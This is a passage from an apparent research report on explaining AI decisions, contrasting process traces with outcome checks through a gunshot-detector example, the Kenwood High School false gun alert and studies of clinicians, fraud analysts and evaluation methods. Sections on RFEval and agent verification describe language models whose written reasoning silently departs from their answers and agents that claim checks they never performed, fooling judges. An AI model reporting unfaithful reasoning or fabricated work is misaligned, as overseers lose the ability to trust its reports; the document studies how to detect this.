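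These results show that a detector's accuracy can't be treated as the accuracy of the officer who uses it. They are weaker evidence that she should be shown a trace. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation have brought little or no improvement, and that the more successful ones were designed to make the system's answer easier to verify, which helps validate the outcome.

The argument about repairing mistakes supports traces more strongly. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and engineers could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour. Many errors are less obvious, and Buijsman expects that a better account of why a system fails would allow more targeted repairs. Even with such an account, developers often have few ways to intervene beyond retraining.

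Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based argument against using an opaque system if it produces better results despite these difficulties. As for people's right to an explanation, Buijsman proposes that the person in charge should be able to explain the decision without referring to the system. The officer could say that she saw an object in the man's hand and that a resident had reported gunfire, and the man can dispute both statements.

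The reliability argument therefore works best where conditions are stable and nearly every outcome is known soon. For example, a laboratory might screen a thousand blood samples a day and settle every result with a second test within a week. If the screening model gets worse, the staff will notice in days, whatever the cause.

The street camera has neither advantage. Suppose a patrol car was visible in 19 of the 20 shooting clips the city used for testing, and the detector caught those 19 by their blue lights, giving it a sensitivity of 95 per cent. The city then shortens its clips so that alarms go out sooner, and only two of the next 20 shootings have a patrol car in the clip. Sensitivity falls to 10 per cent, and the city may not find out until it has collected months of hospital records. The developer could not have predicted this from the test results, but could have seen from a faithful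 trace that shortening the clips was dangerous. The networks that recognised COVID-19 from the lettering on X-rays failed in much the same way at new hospitals.

### Accuracy and faithful reasoning

If accuracy and faithfulness go together, a city that chooses the more accurate of two systems will usually get a more faithful trace as well. Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested whether they do in written reasoning in *RFEval*, using twelve openly available language models and 7,186 problems in seven subjects.

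They first let a model answer normally. Then they planted a flawed argument at the start of its reasoning and let it continue. Suppose the model has correctly said that a table supports a claim, and the planted argument says that it doesn't. If the model follows the argument and answers "not supported", its reasoning is faithful but its answer is wrong. If it continues to reason towards "not supported" and then answers "supported" without explaining the change, the answer is right but the reasoning is unfaithful. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. They count a model as faithful on a problem only if it meets three conditions:

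- the original reasoning and answer fit together;
- the reasoning and answer after the planted argument fit together, or the model explains any change of position;
- the planted argument changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer.

By this standard, 49.7 per cent of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer didn't match after the planted argument. Outputs were faithful 24 per cent of the time for coding, 28 per cent for mathematics and 70 per cent for legal questions.

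After allowing for differences between models and between subjects, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.31. The data are therefore compatible with no link or a modest positive one, but not with one strong enough for accuracy to stand in for faithfulness. The design may have lowered the correlation, because a model that coherently follows a planted error gets the wrong answer. The definition of the third condition is also debatable, because a model that spots the error at once, points it out and keeps its original position throughout does not meet it.

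Angdembay and colleagues had found that reasoning was unfaithful much more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The two findings are compatible, because a wrong answer can be a reason to suspect the reasoning within one set of answers even if a model that gets more answers right overall doesn't reason more faithfully. The tests also defined faithfulness differently.

Training may be part of the reason. Han and colleagues compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers and their format. The faithful share fell from 60 to 46 per cent in one and from 61 to 51 per cent in the other. If that pattern holds more widely, developers who select only for outcomes may make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to how it reached its answers.

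### When a sound process gives the wrong answer

The opposite shortcut in reasoning is to trust a decision because the process behind it was sound. A sound process can use only the evidence it has. Suppose a pistol, a flash and a bang appear together in 20 clips, of which 12 show shootings and eight show actors firing blanks. If nothing else in the clips separates the two groups, a detector that responds to exactly those cues will be right in 12 of its 20 alarms, a precision of 60 per cent. Only evidence from outside the clips, such as a film permit, could raise that figure.

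Other errors enter later, when someone carries out a good plan badly. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate causal effects from data, as an economist might estimate the effect of a policy. They scored four stages separately: recognising a suitable method, specifying the design, writing code that runs, and getting the right estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was within 50% of the reference value, so if the reference was 2, anything from 1 to 3 passed.

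Even with this generous margin, 66 of the 426 analyses that ran without error (15.5 per cent) failed. In 40 the estimate was too far off, and 26 gave no usable estimate. With a margin of 10 per cent, the failure rate was 27.2 per cent. In an earlier trial on a single problem, all nine models produced code that ran. Models from two companies gave the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, and an observer might well have taken their agreement as confirmation.

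Running without error is a weak test of a process. In a stricter test, the models received a reference design and its technical conventions, such as how to calculate the margin of error. The share of attempts that got both the estimate and its margin of error right rose from 15.0 to 51.5 per cent. A better process helped a great deal, but nearly half the attempts still failed. The conventions may account for some of the gain. On the two newest problems, only models from the family that had built the reference designs improved.

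The stages weren't independent. Ranking the models by how often their code ran gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they were right, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The process check was useful for choosing a model, even though it could not establish that a particular analysis was correct. A police force could likewise treat soundness as a reason to buy one detector over another, but not as proof that somebody has fired a gun.

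### When nobody can observe the outcome

Process evidence is most useful when there is little other evidence. In the earlier example, 19 of the city's 119 alarms were real, so an officer starts with a 16 per cent chance that any given alarm is real. The city could sort those alarms by their traces.

| What the trace marks | Alarms | Real shootings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon, flash or shot | 40 | 16 | 40% |
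| Something else | 79 | 3 | 4% |

A trace that marks a weapon raises the officer's estimate that the alarm is true from 16 to 40 per cent. The trace adds almost no evidence if a detective later finds casings and a wounded man. If nobody finds anything, as with most of New York's gunshot alerts, it remains one of the few pieces of evidence about whether the alarm was true.

The city could calculate the 40 per cent only because it knew the outcomes of earlier alarms. Without such records, a trace that looks sound would justify some extra confidence, but nobody could say how much.

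Scientific research has a similar problem, because it may take years to learn whether a proposed drug works. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) scores the outcome and the process of AI research systems separately. The process score covers six abilities: using tools, repairing errors, considering alternatives, staying consistent, grounding claims in evidence and stating the limits of a conclusion. Language models grade 25 narrower items on a scale from 0 to 2. One proposes a grade with quotations from the log of the system's actions, another argues for a different grade, and a third settles any remaining disagreement. A check against the log prevents them from relying on invented quotations.

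For 409 attempts with known outcomes, the rank correlation between the process and outcome scores was 0.51. It ranged from 0.65 for training and running language models to 0.24 for designing the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The process score was clearly informative, but in the protein work a well-conducted attempt was only slightly more likely to succeed than a poorly conducted one. Wang and colleagues caution that the pooled figures mix tasks with different scales. It is also an assumption that the correlation holds for problems whose outcomes are unknown.

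### Keeping the process judge blind to the outcome

Wang and colleagues hide the verified outcome from the judges of the process. They also withhold the system's identity and private reasoning, so the judges see only its visible actions and their results. The one exception is a check for fabricated work, which may use the outcome.

There is a good reason for this in human psychology. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, telling them everything relevant that the decision-maker had known and how each decision had turned out. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good than when it was bad, although those who were asked said that the result shouldn't count.

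Reviewers of the street camera could easily do the same. They might excuse a detector for relying on a patrol car's blue lights because there really was a shooting beside the car, and condemn one for relying on a pistol, a flash and a bang because the gunman turned out to be an actor. The process score would then partly repeat the outcome score, so the city would count the same evidence twice. To prevent this, the city could give reviewers a mix of traces from true and false alarms and reveal the outcomes only after they have recorded their verdicts.

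Blinding is rarely complete. A log of scientific work may include the results of tests that the system ran on its own predictions, and a judge can often guess from these how well the attempt went. This may account for some of the correlation that Wang and colleagues found. Only the person grading the process has to be blind to the outcomes. The investigators who choose which cases to review need to know them, because a city with few reviewers should look at more of its false alarms and misses than of its ordinary successes.

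### Judging the work without a record of it

A judge with no access to the process may still appear to assess it well. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that check the work of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. For example, an agent might have to review a user's spending and update a report. A judge can check the outcome criterion "The saved goal is $20,000" in the finished report, but the direct evidence for the process criterion "The agent consulted the bank account before reporting the total" is in the log of the agent's actions.

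The researchers used 100 tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, including 411 about the process. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that the judge finds. A perfect score is 1. Gandalf, an existing judge that was given the agent's answer and the final state of its files but not the log, scored 0.90 on the process criteria. Sauron, the researchers' own judge, was given the log and scored 0.97.

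Part of Gandalf's success is legitimate, because some actions leave evidence in the finished files. In other cases, a judge can infer what the agent did from the agent's report, which works as long as agents usually report truthfully. But the report is a shortcut, like the blue lights, because an agent can write "I checked the account" without checking it.

Sanayei and colleagues tested this weakness with 637 pairs of runs. Each pair had one clean run and one with a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim or a skipped step.

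| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf without the log | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the log | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

Without the log, Gandalf was barely better than chance at telling the runs apart. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because many of the faults were visible only in the log, and the researchers who chose the faults also built the winning judge. But the faults visible only in the log are the ones that matter if developers use a judge's verdicts as training rewards, because an agent could be rewarded for work it never did, and training would then encourage more false reports.

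Even with access to the log, Gandalf flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones when an agent's claims conflicted with the final state of its files. Sauron looks up the source of each claim before accepting it, and compares the log with the final state. In one illustration, a saved report listed the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data in the log showed $1,832.48. The report looked complete and the agent had consulted the right account, so only comparing the report with the log exposed the error.

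### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at a pupil outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed him and searched him. An Omnilert detector that searches the school district's camera footage for guns had raised an alarm. According to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, the pupil had been eating crisps with friends after football practice, and the officers found only the empty bag.

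The district had already rejected the alarm. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline in a joint statement with the police and a county councilman.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sent an alert for review. |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
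| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Trained safety staff were supposed to validate or cancel each alert, and only validated alerts were supposed to go to the police. Principals received alerts only for information. The reviewers checked the outcome and got it right within about two minutes, but their answer did not reach the people who acted.

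The state's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings the following month. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which could make a user miss the cancellation message. She noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and learning from the police that they had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the detector on, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. They recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations.

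School officials said at the time that the detector had worked as intended. That can be true of a system designed to send doubtful images to a person, but it doesn't show that the detector's process was sound or that its alarms were usually correct. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, so the response to alerts depended almost entirely on human review. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers at the scene began to doubt the alert.

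Everyone now agrees that there was no gun, but accounts differ on why the detector reacted. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, an Omnilert spokesperson attributes the alert to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the pupil held it. The inspector general's report says the detector did not identify the bag as a threat, and attributes the alert to the movement, position and angle of the pupil's hand. In an interview quoted by ABC 17 News, the pupil said he had held the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

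The right repair depends on what caused the alert. If the colouring and lighting caused it, more training images of shiny packaging might help. If the hand caused it, the detector could raise the same alarm over a phone or a wallet. Omnilert could find out by filming the same gesture under the same lights with the bag, with a plain object and with an empty hand, and comparing the detector's scores.

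CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* (2026) reports that current and former students are suing the school district, the police department and Omnilert. The complaint, filed on 17 November 2026, raises questions about the accuracy of the technology that AI gun detection companies sell, according to Eberhart's *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (2026). Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026) reports the allegation that school officials used the detector without standards or protocols to protect against false alerts. The district's statement describes a protocol, so the argument may depend on whether it was adequate and whether staff knew it.

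The pupil is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general concluded that the detector showed no bias because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software doesn't consider race or gender and focuses on a moving object. That describes the process, but whether Black pupils face more false alarms is a question about outcomes. A detector that doesn't use race could still raise more false alarms for some groups, for instance if a dark object is harder to distinguish from a dark hand on camera. The district could test this by comparing false-alarm rates between groups of pupils, allowing for how often each group appears on camera. Its thousands of cancelled alerts would provide far more cases than most cities have for a gunshot detector. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which testing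 the detector can't show.

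## What people do with each layer

An officer who receives a shooting alarm with an explanation still has to decide whether to send a unit, and the explanation is useful only if it helps her decide better. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely do this. According to the paper, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the system's answer is correct, and most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer. The paper calls checking the answer "verification", but this report counts it as outcome validation.

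### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's main example is a system that judges whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can see within seconds whether the path crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes the system got wrong. The pair can do better than either would alone, even if the system is less accurate than she is. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance.

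A line that crosses a wall shows that the drawn path is wrong, but there may still be another way through. How much a drawn path helps also depends on the question. If the system claims that one of three exits is the nearest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit would not help much, while drawing the shortest path to each of the three would.

A saliency map on a street clip may help the officer spot an umbrella that the detector misclassified as a pistol, but it can't rule out that the person is an actor firing blanks.

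Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and judged that in 24 of them the explanation did not let people check the answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and system together did not outperform whichever was better alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In all five results where people could check the answer, the person and system together outperformed either alone. The table compares the detection tasks with the maze.

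| Task | What the explanation showed | Could people check the answer? | Did the pair outperform both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | The features that counted most | No | No |
| Deceptive reviews (two studies) | Highlighted words | No | No |
| Toxic comments | Highlighted words | No | No |
| Mazes | A path | Yes | Yes |

Highlighted words fail for deceptive reviews because a reader who learns that the system reacted to "luxurious" still doesn't know whether the reviewer ever stayed at the hotel.

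The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed a check, and they did so after the results were published. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. If a detector is right 90 per cent of the time and an explanation raises the officer's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the explanation has helped her, but it would still appear in the table as a failure. The five successes involved mazes and questions with definite answers, not detection.

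Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of an AI system's process seldom help with a single decision. The system may be wrong for a believable reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion. Or it may be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer from scratch and saves no time.

They even call faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, since an invented reason would be enough if it let the person check the answer. But they accept that people can learn from faithful explanations over time what the system is good at, and that accounts of the process may be better suited to debugging and audit. Their argument doesn't cover a developer who is looking for shortcuts in a model's reasoning.

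### Judging reliance by its result or its strategy

Many researchers want explanations to produce "appropriate reliance", and Fok and Weld show that the phrase has two meanings. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the system's advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepts the advice when she can expect the system to do better than she would, given what she knows at the time.

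Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the system gives the same advice on both. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, then when reliance is graded by outcome, the loan officer was right to follow the advice in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing she knew could have distinguished them.

It can also hide large differences in results. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 classes with help from a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Its explanations always let both of them tell when it is right. They accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. Working alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent.

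Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55

Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but one is right 82 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent. A trial that reported only reliance would not show this difference.

For the street camera, the strategy-graded version seems the fairer way to judge an officer. In the earlier example, an alarm with a call from a resident had a 66 per cent chance of being real. An officer who sends a unit to every such alarm will find no shooting about a third of the time, which doesn't make her policy bad. Fok and Weld add that a person who misjudges her own accuracy can follow a reasonable-looking strategy and still get poor results, so they prefer to measure the combined performance of the person and the system.

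### Help that does not reveal the answer

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the claim that an explanation has to be verifiable to be useful. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who draws every correct inference from the information she has. A program computes the explanation from the clip and the detector's answer, so the explanation can't contain anything that those two did not. If R is the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then:

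R(clip, answer, explanation) = R(clip, answer)

The ideal decision-maker therefore gains nothing from any explanation of this kind, but real officers may, because they overlook things. A red patch on a distant hand adds no information to the frame, but it might draw the officer's attention to something they would have missed.

Guo and colleagues use this idea to separate three quantities:

- the theoretic value, which is the best payoff with full use of the clip minus the best payoff for someone who knows only the base rate;
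- the human-complementary value, which is the part of the available information that people's own decisions don't already reflect;
- the behavioural value, which is the measured change in payoff when people receive the explanation.

In a test set where half the alarms are real and each correct decision earns one point, someone who knows only the base rate averages 0.50, and an ideal viewer might average 0.90. If officers already average 0.80 on their own, an explanation can add at most 0.10, and one that raises their average to 0.84 achieves less than half of that. A city can estimate the base-rate and ideal averages before it runs a trial of the explanation, and drop the plan if there is little to gain.

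Guo and colleagues applied the method to two older experiments. Highlighted words raised people's accuracy at detecting deceptive hotel reviews by 10 percentage points, and similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The analysis suggests the results differed because people were poor at spotting deception without help, but already used most of what the explanations could offer when judging whether reviews were positive or negative.

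The hotel result counts against a strict reading of Fok and Weld, since highlighting words raised accuracy even though it doesn't let anyone check whether a review is honest. But highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so most of the gain may have come from the presence of highlights rather than from what they showed about the process. Their presence could have made people read more carefully or trust the system more.

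Guo and colleagues also point out that telling people a model is unreliable, in the same words for every case, can help them make better use of their own knowledge. The officer's 16 per cent figure works this way, because it gives her a reason to look for other evidence. Verifiability is therefore probably one good way for an explanation to help, but not the only one. However, Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve decisions overall.

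### Measuring verifiability

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose balanced verifiability, a score for how well a written justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters judge whether each answer is correct, first without the justification and then with it. The answers are divided into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was right. The score is the unweighted average, across the four groups, of the share of verdicts that are correct with the justification.

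Here are invented results for 100 answers.

| The answer is | Verdict without the justification | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Right | Incorrect | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | Correct | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

balanced verifiability = (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.10) ÷ 4 = 0.61

The justifications mostly made the rater more willing to accept answers. Her correct verdicts rose from 70 to 80, but she caught only 7 of the 20 wrong answers, down from 10. A rater who accepted everything would also get 80 verdicts right, but would score exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

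Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems and were right 83.6 per cent of the time without the justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance. The result suggests that the justifications added little for people who could already do the mathematics. Language models that judged without working through the problem benefited much more, with accuracy rising from 55 to 85 per cent.

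Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters to compare seven other models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models often had lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing justifications. Training one small model on preferences between answers had a similar effect. On grade-school arithmetic, the raters' share of correct verdicts fell from 0.72 to 0.60 in the hardest cell for wrong answers. Rewriting justifications improved the score when it drew on further information, such as other attempts at the same problem or an external fact-check, but not when it only changed the style.

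These were mathematics and factual questions, where a careful reader can often redo the sum or recall the fact. Nobody can repeat a gunshot to check an alarm, so the numbers don't apply to shooting alarms. A city could still use the method by asking officers to judge old alarms with and without the explanation, then averaging the results over real and false alarms that the officers had first judged correctly and incorrectly.

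The score doesn't measure how long the check takes, which matters to an officer with half a minute. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) measure effort instead. Their method shows a security analyst one feature of a flagged case at a time, in order of importance, and counts how many she needs before she recognises a real threat. They point out that an analyst can also miss a threat that the detector has caught. If the detector catches 95 per cent of threats and the analyst recognises 80 per cent of those, together they catch only 76 per cent. They tested their explanations on simulated analysts, so they showed how to measure effort but not how much real analysts would save.

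### True and false traces

The experiment closest to the street camera is in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), where Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked people questions about kitchen videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. They divided 160 online workers among four versions of the program. One group had only the video. Another also saw the system's answer, which was right for 16 of the 20 questions. A third group also got the system's real explanation, which marked the relevant stretches of video and listed the actions, objects and places the system had detected there. The last group got explanations that belonged to other questions.

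People who saw the real explanations made fewer errors than any other group and were faster than people who saw no explanation. Adding the system's answer without an explanation brought no significant improvement over the video alone. People who saw the false explanations made more errors than those who saw no explanation, and they often rejected the system's answer when it was right.

This is good evidence that a trace can help someone judge an outcome. It is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, because clicking on a marked stretch took the viewer straight to the relevant moment, where she could see for herself whether there was an orange. The false explanations pointed to the wrong moments, so they were both unfaithful and useless for checking the answer, and the experiment can't show which fault caused the harm. The distinction may not matter much for a video detector, because an unfaithful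 map will often send the officer to the wrong part of the frame.

The explanations did not teach people how the system worked. Afterwards, everyone who had seen the system's answers tried to predict how it would answer 20 new questions. Those who had seen real explanations did no better than the others.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, studied that kind of understanding. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that had supposedly decided the class. For one group, the heatmap covered the right stretch exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the class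 of 20 more curves.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Predictions that were correct | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Faithfulness clearly mattered, but the gap between the top two groups could be due to chance, and lowering faithfulness from 70 to 55 per cent did no meaningful further harm. Even with perfect maps, many people never did much better than guessing. In the 70 per cent group, 40 per cent of people said they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted its decisions hardly better than chance.

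The curves were deliberately meaningless so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, whereas an officer knows a lot about streets. The simulated AI was also never wrong. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to find out whether people notice a flawed process when a faithful explanation shows it to them.

### Doctors who could see the shortcut

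The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an earlier trial that came close to that test. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model focused on.

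With a reasonable model, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. With a biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The difference of about two points with the biased model could be chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

The heatmaps for the model that judged by age revealed the problem by marking areas of low bone density, which has no bearing on pneumonia. A developer would recognise this as the same kind of problem as the patrol car's blue lights, but most clinicians evidently either missed it or did not know what to do about it. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Even a clinician who recognised the problem could at best have gone back to her unaided judgement, so the heatmap could only limit the harm done by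 the model.

People also make the opposite mistake, which Fok and Weld warn of, and reject a correct answer because of the reasons shown for it. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a lesion that the system correctly called malignant. Seven of the eight doctors who reviewed it thought the system had focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. This is a single case that the researchers chose as controversial, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

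Other medical trials have mostly found small gains or none.

- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent with the AI's answer alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations as well. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20.
- *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Senoner and co-authors in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw saliency maps.
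- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with AI and 88.5 per cent with a saliency map as well, and the last step was not statistically significant.
- *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians trusted half of the false AI diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but each physician saw only one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation.

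The gains are believable because a map of a scan can show the doctor where the suspected lesion is, and she can then judge that spot with her own training. The maps in Jabbour's trial highlighted bone, where doctors had nothing to check. Senoner et al. report that their maps made experts more likely both to follow correct answers and to overrule wrong ones.

People with less knowledge may benefit more from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep specialists, cites earlier research in which inexperienced clinicians benefited most and experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

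Willingness to use a system is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. According to *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, explanations made radiologists significantly more willing to adopt an AI system for staging lung cancer. Greater willingness does not show whether they staged the cancers more accurately.

### Fraud analysts with real cases

Unlike any of the medical trials, an experiment on payment fraud reproduced the conditions of an alarm screen, where most cases are harmless, some mistakes do more harm than others and time is short. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional analysts review real purchases from an online shop. The shop's model automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those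 with high ones. Analysts handle the rest, of which 15 per cent are fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

The researchers measured the results in money. They estimated that blocking an honest $100 purchase cost the shop $80, because the customer might pay another way or never come back. Approving a fraudulent one cost $300. They divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

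| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per case | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% |
| Details and model's score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% |
| The same, with TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% |
| The same, with LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% |
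| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% |

Each row covers 500 purchases, and the times include ten minutes for every case that went to a senior colleague. The score made the analysts faster, but the explanations slowed them down again without significantly changing the losses or the share of frauds caught. The analysts did about as well when the explanations were built from random features, or from irrelevant ones such as the seconds on the time stamp. They still felt more confident with the real explanations and rated the information more highly.

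An earlier study of analysts at the same company, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had found more favourable results for explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues later recruited the same analysts. The 2021 experiment used equal numbers of honest and fraudulent purchases and counted correct decisions. On that measure, explanations recovered much of the accuracy that analysts had lost when they saw the score alone. With the real share of fraud, approving every purchase would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were right in any of the seven conditions.

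The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw the explanations in its later stages, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. The result is still a serious warning for the street camera. The explanations listed features the model had used, and the analysts already had all of that information.

### Comparing two judgements

Users may want something other than an explanation of how the model works. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a team in Norway building a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to demand technical explanations, but when asked what kind they wanted, the clinicians couldn't say. So the team showed three clinicians the estimates for a series of infants, without explanations, and waited for questions.

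The second infant's assessment led to the first useful explanation. The system estimated a 1 per cent risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had seen. The team had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying the same ten seconds of video. The team then graphed the estimated risk for every five seconds. With the third infant, the clinicians went straight to the last half-minute, where the risk rose, and found a clenched fist that they judged harmless. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," one said.

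The system gave the eighth infant a 76 per cent risk, but the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. They watched the video again and carried out a further assessment, in which the infant did poorly. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The graph shows the model's output for each part of the video, but not how the model arrived at it. The clinician uses it to find where her judgement and the system's differ, and she does the checking herself. The developers, who felt responsible for the system's correctness, did want to know which patterns it had found. That fits the original idea that developers lean towards verification and users towards validation. But the study followed nine infants and measured what clinicians did and said, not whether they were right. Clinicians often can't diagnose the condition confidently until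 after a child's first birthday. The street camera's officer also has no time to watch a clip three times, though a detective reviewing it the next day does.

People also do more with explanations than accept or reject an answer. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems and catalogued 60 actions the participants would take. Some were actions within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others were mental, such as trusting the system more. Many would take place outside the system, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. Calling the film crew about a shooting alarm is an action of this last kind. An explanation that prompts the call is useful even if it doesn't show whether the alarm is correct.

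### A fair test of the layers

None of these experiments tested a layered explanation or a gun detector. Most compared one kind of explanation with no explanation, so they can't show whether a second layer adds anything to the first. The trials planned for layered explanations in 2020 would have needed at least the first four groups below, and the fraud experiment is a good reason to include the fifth.

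| Group | What officers see besides the clip and the alarm |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Process layer | A map of what drove the score |
| Outcome layer | The share of similar alarms that proved real, any calls from residents, and film permits |
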